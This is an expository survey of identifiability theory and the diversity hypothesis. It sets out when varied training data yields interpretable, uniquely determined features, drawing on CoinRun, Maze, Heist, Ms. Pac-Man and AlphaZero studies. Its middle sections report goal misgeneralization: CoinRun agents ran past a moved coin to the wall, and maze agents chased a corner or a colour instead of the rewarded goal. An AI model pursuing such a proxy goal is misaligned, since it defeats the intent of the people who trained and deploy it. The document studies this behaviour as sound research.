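# Does diversity in the training distribution make learned features more identifiable and interpretable?

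## Features, latent factors and the kinds of diversity

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. Programmers do not choose those numbers. Training adjusts the network's weights until the final output is good enough, whatever the intermediate numbers turn out to be. Some of them track things that people have words for, such as the edge of a platform in a video game, but many track nothing that anyone has managed to describe. People who want to check or correct what a network has learned would prefer more of the numbers to be describable, and two groups of researchers hold that varied training data helps. One group, whose work grew out of statistics, proves theorems about when the data leave a model only one way, or nearly one way, to represent its inputs. The other runs experiments, training game-playing agents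 and vision models on more or less varied data and then examining the features they learned. The two groups use the word "diversity" for different things, so some of their apparent agreement rests on the shared word.

### From pixels to features

*An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) treats an image as the output of a virtual renderer whose inputs include an object class, a color and a position. For an image of a red square near the left edge of a black frame, these inputs are "square", "red" and the square's location. The inputs are called latent factors because the network receives only the pixels of the rendered image.

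The network computes a vector of activations at each layer from the image's pixels. This vector is the image's representation at that layer. A feature is a unit (a single entry in the vector) or a direction (a weighted sum of entries) that responds to some property of the input. A feature need not match a latent factor. It may respond to redness wherever the shape is, but it may also respond only to red squares on the left, or to a pixel pattern that has no name but was common in training.

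The simplest way to look for a factor is a linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. Researchers freeze the network, collect its representations of many images in which position is known, and fit a linear model that predicts position from the activations. A good fit shows that the layer carries position in linear form, but not that the network uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a probe on one layer of a language model may predict refusal well, although a different concept in an earlier layer drives both the activations and the refusal. Probes also need labels, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE rewrites activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each vector represents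 one interpretable concept.

### Identifiability

Identifiability means that the data and the training objective determine the representation, up to a simple transformation. The strict version, which allows no transformation, comes from statistics. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) call a model with parameters θ identifiable if P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂, meaning that two different parameter settings never give the same distribution of data. They give the example of a computer that simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reporting heads if the number is positive. This model is not identifiable because the chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 5, σ = 5.

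Images have the same problem. Suppose hue *c* and position *p* follow independent bell curves of equal width. Rotating the pair (*c*, *p*) by any angle gives a new pair with exactly the same distribution. A second renderer that undoes the rotation before drawing will produce the same images from the new pair, so nothing in the pixels favors one pair over the other. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) showed that a deep latent-variable model is unidentifiable whenever its latent factors have a single fixed distribution, whatever the shape of that distribution.

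Even where theorems do restore uniqueness, they usually restore it only up to a class of transformations. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, write the condition as *f* ∘ *g* = *h*. Here *g* is the renderer, *f* is the network, and *h* is the combined map from true factors to learned units. The network identifies the factors if *h* belongs to the allowed class. With hue and position as the factors, the common classes look like this:

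| Allowed transformation | Example of the two learned units | Does each unit follow one factor? |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | (3*p*, −2*c*) | Yes |
| Elementwise nonlinear | (*p*³, tanh *c*) | Yes, on a warped scale |
| Rotation | ((*c* − *p*)/√2, (*c* + *p*)/√2) | No |
| Any invertible linear map | (*c* + *p*, *c* + 2*p*) | No |

The bottom row retains all the information. Position is the second unit minus the first, and hue is twice the first minus the second. A linear probe would recover both perfectly, even though neither unit represents hue alone.

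This makes the usual scores misleading. R², the share of a factor's variance that a linear probe explains, is the same for the top and bottom rows. The main alternative, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each unit with one factor and averages the correlations. It can penalize mixing, but it is unreliable when the factors are correlated. When Joshi and colleagues made the factors strongly correlated, encoders that mixed them scored as high as 0.97 out of 1. A lack of diversity can therefore inflate this score, for example in a dataset where red shapes are nearly always on the left.

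### Consistent or correct

Papers have used "identifiability" for two different properties, which Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) name separately in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. Statistical identifiability means that independent training runs learn the same representation *f*, up to a simple transformation *h* (*f*₁ ≈ *h* ∘ *f*₂). Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the latent factors *u* that generated the data, again up to a simple transformation (*h* ∘ *f* ≈ *u*). Both definitions allow a small error because no two real networks match exactly.

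They compared two independently trained copies of ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and found that the error depended on which transformations were allowed when aligning them. Matching the units of one copy to the units of the other left an average error of 0.382, as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space. Allowing a rotation and a change of scale cut the error to 0.206, and allowing any linear map cut it to 0.175. The layout of the space was fairly similar in the two copies, but the axes were much less similar.

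Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because if every run matches the true factors up to a linear map, any two runs must also match each other up to a linear map. The converse fails. For example, if we fit a straight line to points on the curve *y* = *x*², with *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1, every fit with enough data returns the line *y* = *x* − 1/6, even though the true relationship is a curve. Nelson and colleagues give misspecified regression of this sort as one example and a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, as another. The visible parts of an image do not always determine the hidden ones, so reconstruction stays imperfect, but the encoder may still come out the same in every run without recovering the process that made the images.

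In the colored-shapes example, suppose that every red shape in the training set is on the left and every blue one is on the right. Repeated training runs could all learn the same feature, one that separates red shapes on the left from blue shapes on the right but represents neither color nor position on its own. Adding images of red shapes on the right might fix this, but more runs or more images of the same kind would not.

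It is not always obvious whether a theorem guarantees statistical or structural identifiability. Nelson and colleagues class the main result of Khemakhem and colleagues as statistical; it becomes structural only if the real data came from a process of the form the model assumes.

### Interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which people can correctly say what a feature responds to and what it does. One way to measure it is to have people rate features. In *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 study of an agent that plays the video game CoinRun, two researchers rated features partly on how consistently each one focused on the same objects. Another way is to label a feature, for instance "red things", and test whether the label predicts when the feature is active on new inputs. The most demanding way is to predict what an edit to the network will change, then make the edit and check.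 The CoinRun researchers did this when they tried to blind their agent to one kind of obstacle and counted its failures.

These measurements are not equally strong evidence. Ratings are subjective. Label-based scores can be high even on random structure, as Joshi and colleagues point out in their paper on causality, and a good score shows only that the label and activation are correlated. A correct forecast is less likely to be luck, but it doesn't rule out that the network has a second way to produce the same behavior.

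None of the three checks whether the features are unique, and features can be identifiable without being interpretable, or the reverse. A network with the units (*c* + *p*, *c* + 2*p*) has identified hue and position up to a linear map, but a person who inspected either unit alone would struggle to describe it. Even if each unit encoded a single latent factor, people may have no word for that factor. Hyvärinen and colleagues, whose work built much of the theory, concede that the components found by deep networks are often very hard to interpret. Conversely, readable SAE features need not be the only ones that fit the activations, so their readability is not evidence of identifiability. A theorem that derives identifiability from diverse data therefore does not guarantee interpretable features.

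### Five things called diversity

Four colors and four shapes make sixteen combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, train image classifiers on grids like this one and vary two quantities separately: the number of samples, and combination coverage, the share of possible combinations that occur in training. Discussions of "more data" often don't distinguish the two. In one of their examples, each value of one concept appears with only two of the four values of the other, so training covers eight of the sixteen combinations. Showing each combination at eight positions and twelve rotations yields 768 images. Adding a thousand images at in-between angles would more than double the dataset but leave coverage at one half. Even a very large dataset can lack many combinations. Uselis and colleagues found that most of the adjective-noun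 pairs they checked were missing from LAION-400M, a web-scale collection of captioned images, and "melted apple" is among the pairs that occur rarely or never.

Vision experiments can vary one of these quantities while holding the other fixed, but experiments with game-playing agents mostly cannot, because each new randomly generated level changes both the images and the arrangement of objects. Reizinger and colleagues see the same confound in self-supervised learning generally, where a larger dataset may help only because it tends to be more varied.

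In identifiability theory, diversity usually means more environments. An environment can be a time segment, a patient in a medical study, a country in an international survey, or any other observed label that changes the distribution of the latent factors. Such a label is called an auxiliary variable. It must also meet a requirement called sufficient variability, which is that it changes the factors in enough independent ways to tell them apart. For the colored shapes, one camera might record widely varying hues at nearly fixed positions while another records the reverse. A hundred cameras that differed only in their spread of hues would not meet the requirement, however many pictures they took.

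Diversity can also mean many tasks. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, study networks that answer several yes-or-no questions about the same input, such as "Is *c* + 2*p* above 1?" Each question divides the space of latent factors with a straight boundary. Their theorem requires the directions of these boundaries to span the whole latent space, which takes at least as many tasks as factors. Fifty questions about hue alone supply only one direction, so the number of tasks is at best a rough guide to their diversity. Reizinger and colleagues leave open whether having more tasks itself improves models or is only a proxy for variety.

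For agents, the counterpart is a set of skills, or distinct ways of behaving. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, call skills diverse if an ideal observer could tell from two consecutive states of the world which skill the agent was using. They treat the skill as an auxiliary variable, which connects this sense of diversity to environments.

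In theory about language models, "diversity" has little to do with variety in the data. A language model multiplies its representation of a text by one output vector for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then turns the resulting scores into probabilities. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) used a diversity condition in its proofs, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) states it in a standard form. The condition requires that the representations and the output vectors each span the whole representation space after a reference vector is subtracted.

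A counterexample in *All or None* (2024) shows what goes wrong when the "diversity" condition fails. Take a two-dimensional representation (*f*₁, *f*₂) and three tokens with output vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their scores are *f*₁, *f*₁ + *f*₂ and *f*₁ − *f*₂. Probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, and *f*₁ cancels from every difference. A second model can therefore change *f*₁ arbitrarily and still make identical predictions. Three tokens are the minimum whose differences could span two dimensions, so having enough tokens does not guarantee that the condition holds. Nielsen and colleagues consider the condition easy to meet in practice, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. But it is mainly a condition on the model, so the fact that a language model satisfies "diversity" is weak evidence about how varied its training text was.

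### Why diversity might matter

Researchers who expect varied data to improve features give two different reasons. The first is that a network trained on diverse data cannot rely on memorized details, so it has to develop general features, which are the ones people can interpret. *Understanding RL Vision* gives this explanation for its diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features arise at a level of abstraction if and only if training is diverse enough at that level. The second reason, from identifiability theory, is that diversity rules out alternative explanations of the data, such as the rotated pair of factors that fits a single environment as well as the true pair does.

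A third view is that optimization and architecture matter more than data. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Human users bred one through an open-ended process, and the other was trained by ordinary gradient descent. They found that the two networks were radically different inside. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) continues that comparison and attributes the difference to what each search process rewards.

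## The diversity hypothesis and the evidence from game-playing agents

The idea that varied training makes a network's features interpretable comes from a study of one agent playing one game. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies, buzzsaws and lava, and collects a coin at the right end. The game generates each level at random, so memorizing a few routes helps little. The network learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, and it was rewarded only for collecting the coin.

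### Reading the CoinRun agent

The network receives one frame at a time, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and has no memory of earlier frames. It outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each of nine button presses, and a value function, which estimates the chance that the agent will finish the level, discounted slightly for the time this will take. After about two billion time steps of training, the agent failed roughly one level in 200.

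Hilton and colleagues wanted to know which activations in a hidden layer raised or lowered the value estimate. Write *A* for the layer's activations on a frame and *F* for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a value. The method they chose, integrated gradients, gives the activations the scores

*A* ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇*F*(α*A*) dα

It scales the activations up from zero to their actual size, averages the slope of the value estimate with respect to each activation along the way, and multiplies each average slope by the activation itself. The scores add up to *F*(*A*) − *F*(0), the difference between the value estimate for this frame and the estimate when the layer's activations are all zero. A positive score marks something that made success look more likely, such as a coin.

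One frame yields thousands of scores, far too many to inspect. The layer has 32 channels, each of which applies a single filter at every position in the frame. The researchers arranged the scores from a few thousand frames in a table with one row per position and one column per channel. Some scores were negative, so they moved the negative parts into separate rows. They then used non-negative matrix factorization to approximate each row as a sum of a few patterns with no negative entries. Each pattern is a direction in the space of channels, and most lay close to a single channel. The researchers labeled each direction by looking at the image patches that activated it most. One responded to coins, one to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

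They tested two of these labels by editing the network. For a feature with direction *v*, they multiplied the weights of the next layer by *P* = *I* − *vv*ᵀ/‖*v*‖², which removes the part of the activations along *v*. If "buzzsaw" is the right label, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws more often and otherwise play as before. Over 10,000 levels, the share that ended in a collision with a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while the share that ended in a collision with a left-moving enemy stayed at 0.16%. Deleting the left-moving enemy feature raised collisions with left-moving enemies to 4.69%. It also raised collisions with right-moving enemies from 0.12% to 0.97%, which is not very surprising because enemies can turn around.

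The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the edit had caused only about two fifths of the possible damage. Repeating the edit never raised that share much past half without harming the agent's other abilities. The network evidently has other ways to detect buzzsaws, which the analysis missed. The edits are not evidence for or against the diversity hypothesis, because the researchers made them only in the agent trained on unlimited levels.

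### The hypothesis and its two halves

All of these features came from the third of the network's five convolutional layers. Hilton and colleagues found the other layers much harder to interpret. The early features seemed to be mostly memorized arrangements of colored pixels, and the late ones mostly uninterpretable mixtures of objects. The third layer locates objects, and CoinRun randomizes where objects are placed. The game has only a few visual patterns and rules, and these never change.

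This match led the team to propose the diversity hypothesis. It holds that a network will usually develop interpretable features at a particular level of abstraction if its training is varied enough at that level, and only if it is. A level of abstraction is something like pixels, objects or strategy. The researchers did not define the term further and listed a precise definition as an open problem.

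They argued for the two directions separately and with different confidence. For "only if", they used the memorization argument that a network trained on little variety does not need general features, and they expected only general features to be interpretable. They conceded that "if" is false when taken strictly, since training does not push a network to develop features that its task does not require, however varied the data. But they thought it holds very often in practice, because a lack of diversity is usually what keeps a network from generalizing. This argument also assumes that people can normally interpret general features, which is open to doubt.

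The close match between the third layer and the randomized objects is also partly due to the network's design. The researchers started with 12 convolutional layers, and the object features were spread over several of them and mixed with less readable features. Reducing the network to five convolutional layers concentrated the object features in one layer. This seemed to help interpretability more than any other change they made for that purpose, and it didn't involve the training data.

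### From 100 levels to 100,000

To test the hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000. They trained two agents at each of seven settings and extracted eight features from each agent. Two researchers then rated the features independently, without being told the number of levels. They considered whether each feature consistently focused on the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. Each setting therefore has four ratings, one from each researcher for each agent.

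| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features interpretable, mean of four ratings | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4%, 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6%, 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10%, 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54%, 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75%, 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70%, 96% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so failure to learn doesn't explain the differences between them. The agents trained on 100 levels had learned something different. In the one described in detail, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as though the network had memorized how many steps were left, and the features behind the estimate focused on irrelevant objects in the background.

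The overall increase in interpretability is large, and no rating at 10,000 levels or more falls below the highest rating at 3,000. But interpretability and generalization do not rise together. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, completion of unseen levels improves by 11 percentage points, while the share of features rated interpretable stays low and, if anything, falls. (The 20% average at 100 levels depends heavily on one rater, who gave 52.5% to an agent that the other rater scored at 8.75%. Without that rating, the average would be 9%.) Between 3,000 and 30,000 levels, completion rises by only 9 points and interpretability by 50. Perhaps a network can improve on new levels for some time by adding a few general features to a mostly memorized solution, and general features replace the memorized ones only when memorizing stops helping. That would fit the numbers, but nobody has tested it.

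Hilton and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in the ratings. The process was subjective and noisy, and the raters were not fully blind, because they could recognize an agent trained on few levels by its smooth value curve. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which introduces some selection bias. The team called the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis itself "highly unproven".

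Another problem with the scoring is that raters marked a feature down if it tied the value estimate to background objects, on the grounds that these should not matter. Yet a feature that responds to one particular background object may be easy to describe. An agent that has memorized its levels will have many such features, and they will score lower even where a person could say exactly what they respond to. To some extent, then, the experiment found that agents that memorize levels have features that reflect memorization, which is close to true by definition. The extraction method adds to this problem because it selects the directions that matter most to the value estimate. An agent trained on 100 levels may still detect buzzsaws somewhere in the same layer. It completed 63% of levels it had never seen, which would be hard to do by counting steps alone.

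The team also tried to add diversity at a lower level of abstraction. They retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork, and separately added two kinds of noise to the images. If low-level features had been unreadable only because the images lacked low-level variety, these changes should have helped. The team judged the results using feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. This technique often produces recognizable textures and object parts for networks trained on photographs, but for the CoinRun agent it produced featureless clouds of color, both before and after each change.

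Their explanation is that CoinRun requires very little visual skill. A few pixels are enough to tell a buzzsaw from a box, even when the artwork varies, so the network can keep using shortcuts. They suggested that diversity may need to be judged relative to what the task requires. This is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because whenever varied training fails to produce readable features, a defender can reply that the task did not require the network to use the variation. To rule this out, researchers would need a way to measure what a task requires before they look at the features, and Hilton and colleagues did not offer one.

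### No direct replication

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the level-count experiment. Pandey (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed five kinds of agent in procedurally generated environments, but studied the effect of intrinsic motivation (a built-in reward for exploring) on what they attend to and learn, not the effect of the number of levels.

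Later and parallel work tests one step of the argument, the link between diversity and generalization. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels that includes a version of CoinRun. In one experiment, agents played a fixed sequence of levels, moving to the next level only when they had finished the current one. They became competent at the first several levels in most games, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. This supports the reasoning behind "only if", at least as far as incentives go. Nobody examined the agents' features, so the result does not show that they were unreadable.

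The link is weaker in other experiments. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) trained agents to reassemble scrambled pictures from a pool of one, five or ten images. Agents trained on larger pools generally did worse on altered versions of their training images, and agents failed on entirely new images at every pool size. Ten images is very few, so these agents may be on the flat part of the CoinRun curve, where a little more variety still left memorizing as the easier option. *Witness* (2026) trained a model on puzzle games with fixed boards and found that it improved about as much on unseen boards with the same rules as on the training boards. The paper concluded that varied boards were unnecessary, but the model could already complete some levels before this training, so it may have had general features from the start. How much diversity an agent needs seems to depend on what it has already learned.

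### The coin and the wall

The CoinRun agent with unlimited levels had a readable coin feature, and coins appeared to raise its value estimate. But in every level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin there and tested them with it at random reachable positions. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills under new conditions but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

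Members of the same team put Hilton's published agent through this test, and it too ignored the coin unless it happened to bump into it. They also applied Hilton's analysis tools to levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer received any positive attribution, and they found several features that mixed coins with buzzsaws or colored ground instead of one clean coin feature. They considered these results inconclusive. A more direct check on one of their own agents gave a clearer result. Across 950 images from different stages of a level, the agent's value estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

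The label "coin" was therefore reasonable on the levels where people had assigned it, but it did not reliably predict what the agent would do elsewhere. Hilton and colleagues had noticed why the label was ambiguous. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so if the value estimate ought to rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Its predictions would be about the same either way. The same identifiability problem arises when every red shape in a dataset is on the left. Adding a hundred thousand new layouts does not help if the coin and the wall appear together in all of them.

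*CoinRun* (2023) shows that training on many levels helps little. Its standard agent trained on 100,000 levels, the largest number in Hilton's experiment, and raters in that experiment had judged 84% of features interpretable at that setting. When the coin moved, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, only a few percentage points more than expected from running into it by chance.

A small amount of the right variation works much better. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the basic failure and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues concluded that procedural generation alone is not sufficient and that "diversity of a different sort is needed". These results make it likely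 that the agents came to represent the coin separately from the wall, but they concern only behavior. The added variation could instead have changed how the agents used a coin feature they already had.

The amount of variation needed differs between games. In Procgen's Maze, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese always in the top right corner, and those agents went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The team then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance on fully random positions improved, but the agents kept relying on the corner, which was still a fairly good though imperfect strategy, until the region was quite large.

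Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined one of these maze networks. Its first layer had readable maps of walls, paths and corners, and the next part of the network had maps that picked out the mouse. They found no map that was active only at the cheese, although the cheese is one of the most distinctive things on the screen. One possible explanation they give is that the network didn't need such a map, since the cheese was always in much the same place. That would fit the diversity hypothesis well, because the layout of the walls varied from maze to maze and the position of the cheese hardly did. But they judged pictures of activations by eye, mostly in early layers, and other tests in the paper showed the network responding to the cheese to some extent. Low resolution in the maps could also explain why they found none specific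 to the cheese.

Langosco and colleagues let the CoinRun agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. The value estimate peaked just in front of the wall, where the coin normally stands, but the agent kept going and passed through the wall in all 114 trials. The policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin. This also makes such agents harder to interpret, because Hilton's features came from an analysis of the value function, and features that explain an agent's value estimates may not explain its actions.

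### Color, shape and the random seed

In a second Maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues tested which property of a goal an agent tracks when two always occur together. They rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apparently preferring color to shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, followed this up with more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million test episodes. They first noticed that the original comparison was uneven, because shrinking the game's images for the network made lines vanish about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They then built a simpler maze that kept both objects visible, trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed (which sets the initial weights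 and the sequence of levels), and tested them with lines and gems of different colors.

Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the choice was between the gem and a green line, many chose the line while others still chose the gem. The difference comes from how a computer stores color. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using the red grid alone, the green grid alone, or both. If it relies on the green grid, it will also go to a green line, and a person watching might conclude that it is choosing by shape. On plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variance in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The other 44% is unexplained, and a few agents may really have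 learned shape.

These agents lack even consistency between runs, which identifiability requires, at least in how they recognize the goal. The same procedure with different seeds produced agents that performed equally well in training but relied on different properties. In another batch of 512 agents, trained to find a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Random layouts and goal positions did not prevent this, because the color of the goal never varied. Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred the features from behavior without inspecting them, and they acknowledged that a maze this simple may not be diverse enough for agents to learn anything more meaningful. Still, the variation between seeds is a reason for caution about the CoinRun study, which had only two agents per setting.

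### A Heist agent with unlimited levels

Heist, another Procgen game, provides a test of the "if" half of the hypothesis. The player collects up to three keys (blue, then green, then red), opens the matching locks and reaches a gem. A researcher at the University of Cape Town trained a network with five convolutional layers, modeled on Hilton's, on an unlimited supply of Heist levels for a master's thesis. The keys are clearly relevant to the task and the levels are as varied as the generator can make them, so one might expect a readable channel for each key.

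Individual channels in the first layer detected particular objects, some with over 90% accuracy. Deeper in the network, where the agent chooses its next target, the same channels were active for every target and only their activation strength changed. The researcher placed a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem at the same spot in otherwise identical mazes and compared the activations over time. In the deepest convolutional layer, the curves for different objects had an average correlation of 0.93 but different heights. A linear probe on that layer identified the current target with 97.6% accuracy, so the layer did encode the target, though not with a separate channel for each key. Sparse autoencoders did not find a cleaner set of features either.

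The mechanism was fairly simple. Strongly negative activations marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they faded as it collected each object. When the researcher held the activations in chosen regions at zero, the agent avoided those regions in every test, although nothing blocked its way. Even adding the same number to every activation in a layer could redirect the agent. In a maze without locks, the unaltered agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time, but when the researcher added 4.8 to every activation in the deepest convolutional layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time.

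Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on what one means by interpretable. Someone inspecting the deeper channels one by one would not find a "green key" channel, but someone who worked out the mechanism could predict the result of an edit, which is the more demanding standard. The training may also not have been diverse in the relevant respect. The keys come in the same order in every level, so "the next target is the green key" and "the agent is one key into the level" are nearly equivalent. The network could use a single signal that tracks progress through the level, and it seems to have done roughly this. Varying the order of the keys might have forced it to separate the two, but the thesis did not test this. Most of its results also come from one saved version of one agent.

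### Readable features from a single game

If interpretable features arise only when training is diverse, then agents that train on a narrow task should not have them. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie trained 24 small networks to play Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The networks' neurons did not correspond to recognizable concepts. DuPlessie then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on each network's second-to-last layer. Between 70% and 85% of these features were dead, meaning they never activated in a large sample of games. Of the features he inspected that activated at a moderate rate, most were interpretable, though a large minority were not.

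One of his examples doesn't fit well with the argument behind "only if". The feature is active on about 8% of frames, most strongly when the player has just taken the power-up in the bottom right corner and is leaving. It makes the network less likely to move down or right, which makes sense because the player has already eaten most of the dots there. The feature is easy to understand even though it is tied to one corner of a particular maze, so a feature apparently need not be general to be interpretable.

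The training did have some variety, though. Ms. Pac-Man's ghosts respond predictably to the player's moves, and DuPlessie worried that the networks would memorize a winning sequence. He therefore made them repeat their previous action a quarter of the time and act randomly on a share of the remaining moves that fell from 20% to 5%. Each network also played 20,000 games. He trained no comparison networks without the randomness, so we cannot tell whether the readable features depended on it. The ratings came from inspecting several features by hand, with no blinding.

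*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied a different network, which plays a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Every interpretable feature that sparse autoencoders found in it was already present in some individual channel. For features that represent actions, the channels matched the labels better than the autoencoders did, by an average of 5.9% on a standard accuracy score. Although Sokoban is a single game, it can contain a great many different puzzles, and an agent that has to solve new ones cannot rely on memorizing solutions.

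The evidence from chess is stronger. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether linear probes could recover human chess concepts from its activations. They took some concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a piece is pinned. They constrained the probes to use few activations, and compared them with probes trained on the raw board or trained to predict random numbers.

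Probes recovered many concepts more accurately from the middle of the trained network than from the board itself. From the tenth of the network's 20 blocks onward, a probe explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score. Probes could barely recover other concepts, many of which involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect this is partly because each probe could use only a limited number of activations, and there are more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece. They also caution that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with a concept.

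AlphaZero trained on one game with fixed rules, but it saw a wide variety of positions, partly because it chose among good moves at random for the first 30 turns and had noise mixed into its move preferences throughout. The concepts that the probes recovered are properties of positions. Chess is therefore consistent with the hypothesis, which concerns diversity "at a given level of abstraction", in this case the level of positions. It is a weak test, though, because nobody trained an AlphaZero on a restricted set of positions to see whether the concepts would disappear. The same is true of Ms. Pac-Man and Sokoban. A convincing counterexample to "only if" would be an agent that had readable features despite having demonstrably memorized its training data, and none of these agents has been shown to have done so.

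The chess studies also show how much a feature's interpretability depends on who is judging it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero's representations for concepts without starting from a list of human ones, then tested whether four of the world's top grandmasters could understand and apply those concepts after studying example positions. These concepts might look like noise to a casual player. If Hilton's two raters had assessed chess features, their scores would have reflected their knowledge of chess as well as the network's training.

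McGrath and colleagues repeated their analysis on a second training run and found that the concepts developed in a remarkably similar way, whereas the maze agents' preferences changed with the seed. These findings are not directly comparable, so the contrast doesn't show that the greater variety of chess positions made the difference. Probes can recover king safety from two networks that encode it along quite different directions, and two maze agents that choose different objects may still share most of their features.

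## How varied conditions can identify latent factors

The maze agents preferred different objects after the same training because several features fit their training levels equally well. Identifiability theory addresses this kind of ambiguity in models simple enough to permit proofs. Its best-known result about nonlinear models is that infinitely many representations explain the same images if the latent factors are independent and the renderer can be any smooth, invertible function. Later theorems show that images from several environments can remove the ambiguity if the environments differ in the right ways.

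### Why independence is not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods for recovering independent factors from their mixtures, such as individual voices from several recordings of a crowded room. In linear ICA, each measurement is a weighted sum of the factors, and the rotation problem disappears if the factors do not follow bell curves. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain in their 2023 review that a sum of independent variables is usually closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves. We can therefore find the original factors by searching for the weighted sums of the measurements that look least like bell curves.

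This no longer works when the renderer is nonlinear. In 1952 the statistician Georges Darmois gave a construction that produces independent but wrong factors from any data. For the colored shapes, with hue *c* and position *p*, the first learned unit is the sum *c* + *p*. The second is the image's rank by position among images with the same sum, from 0 for the leftmost to 1 for the rightmost. For every sum, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the rank is independent of the sum. The two units also keep all the information, because the sum and the rank determine the position, and subtracting the position from the sum gives the hue. Yet both units mix hue with position. Stretching their scales can also give them the same distributions as the true factors.

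The choice of *c* + *p* was arbitrary, so the same method yields endless alternatives. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed how to construct families of such solutions and proved that there are always infinitely many if nothing limits the renderer. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many invertible transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one.

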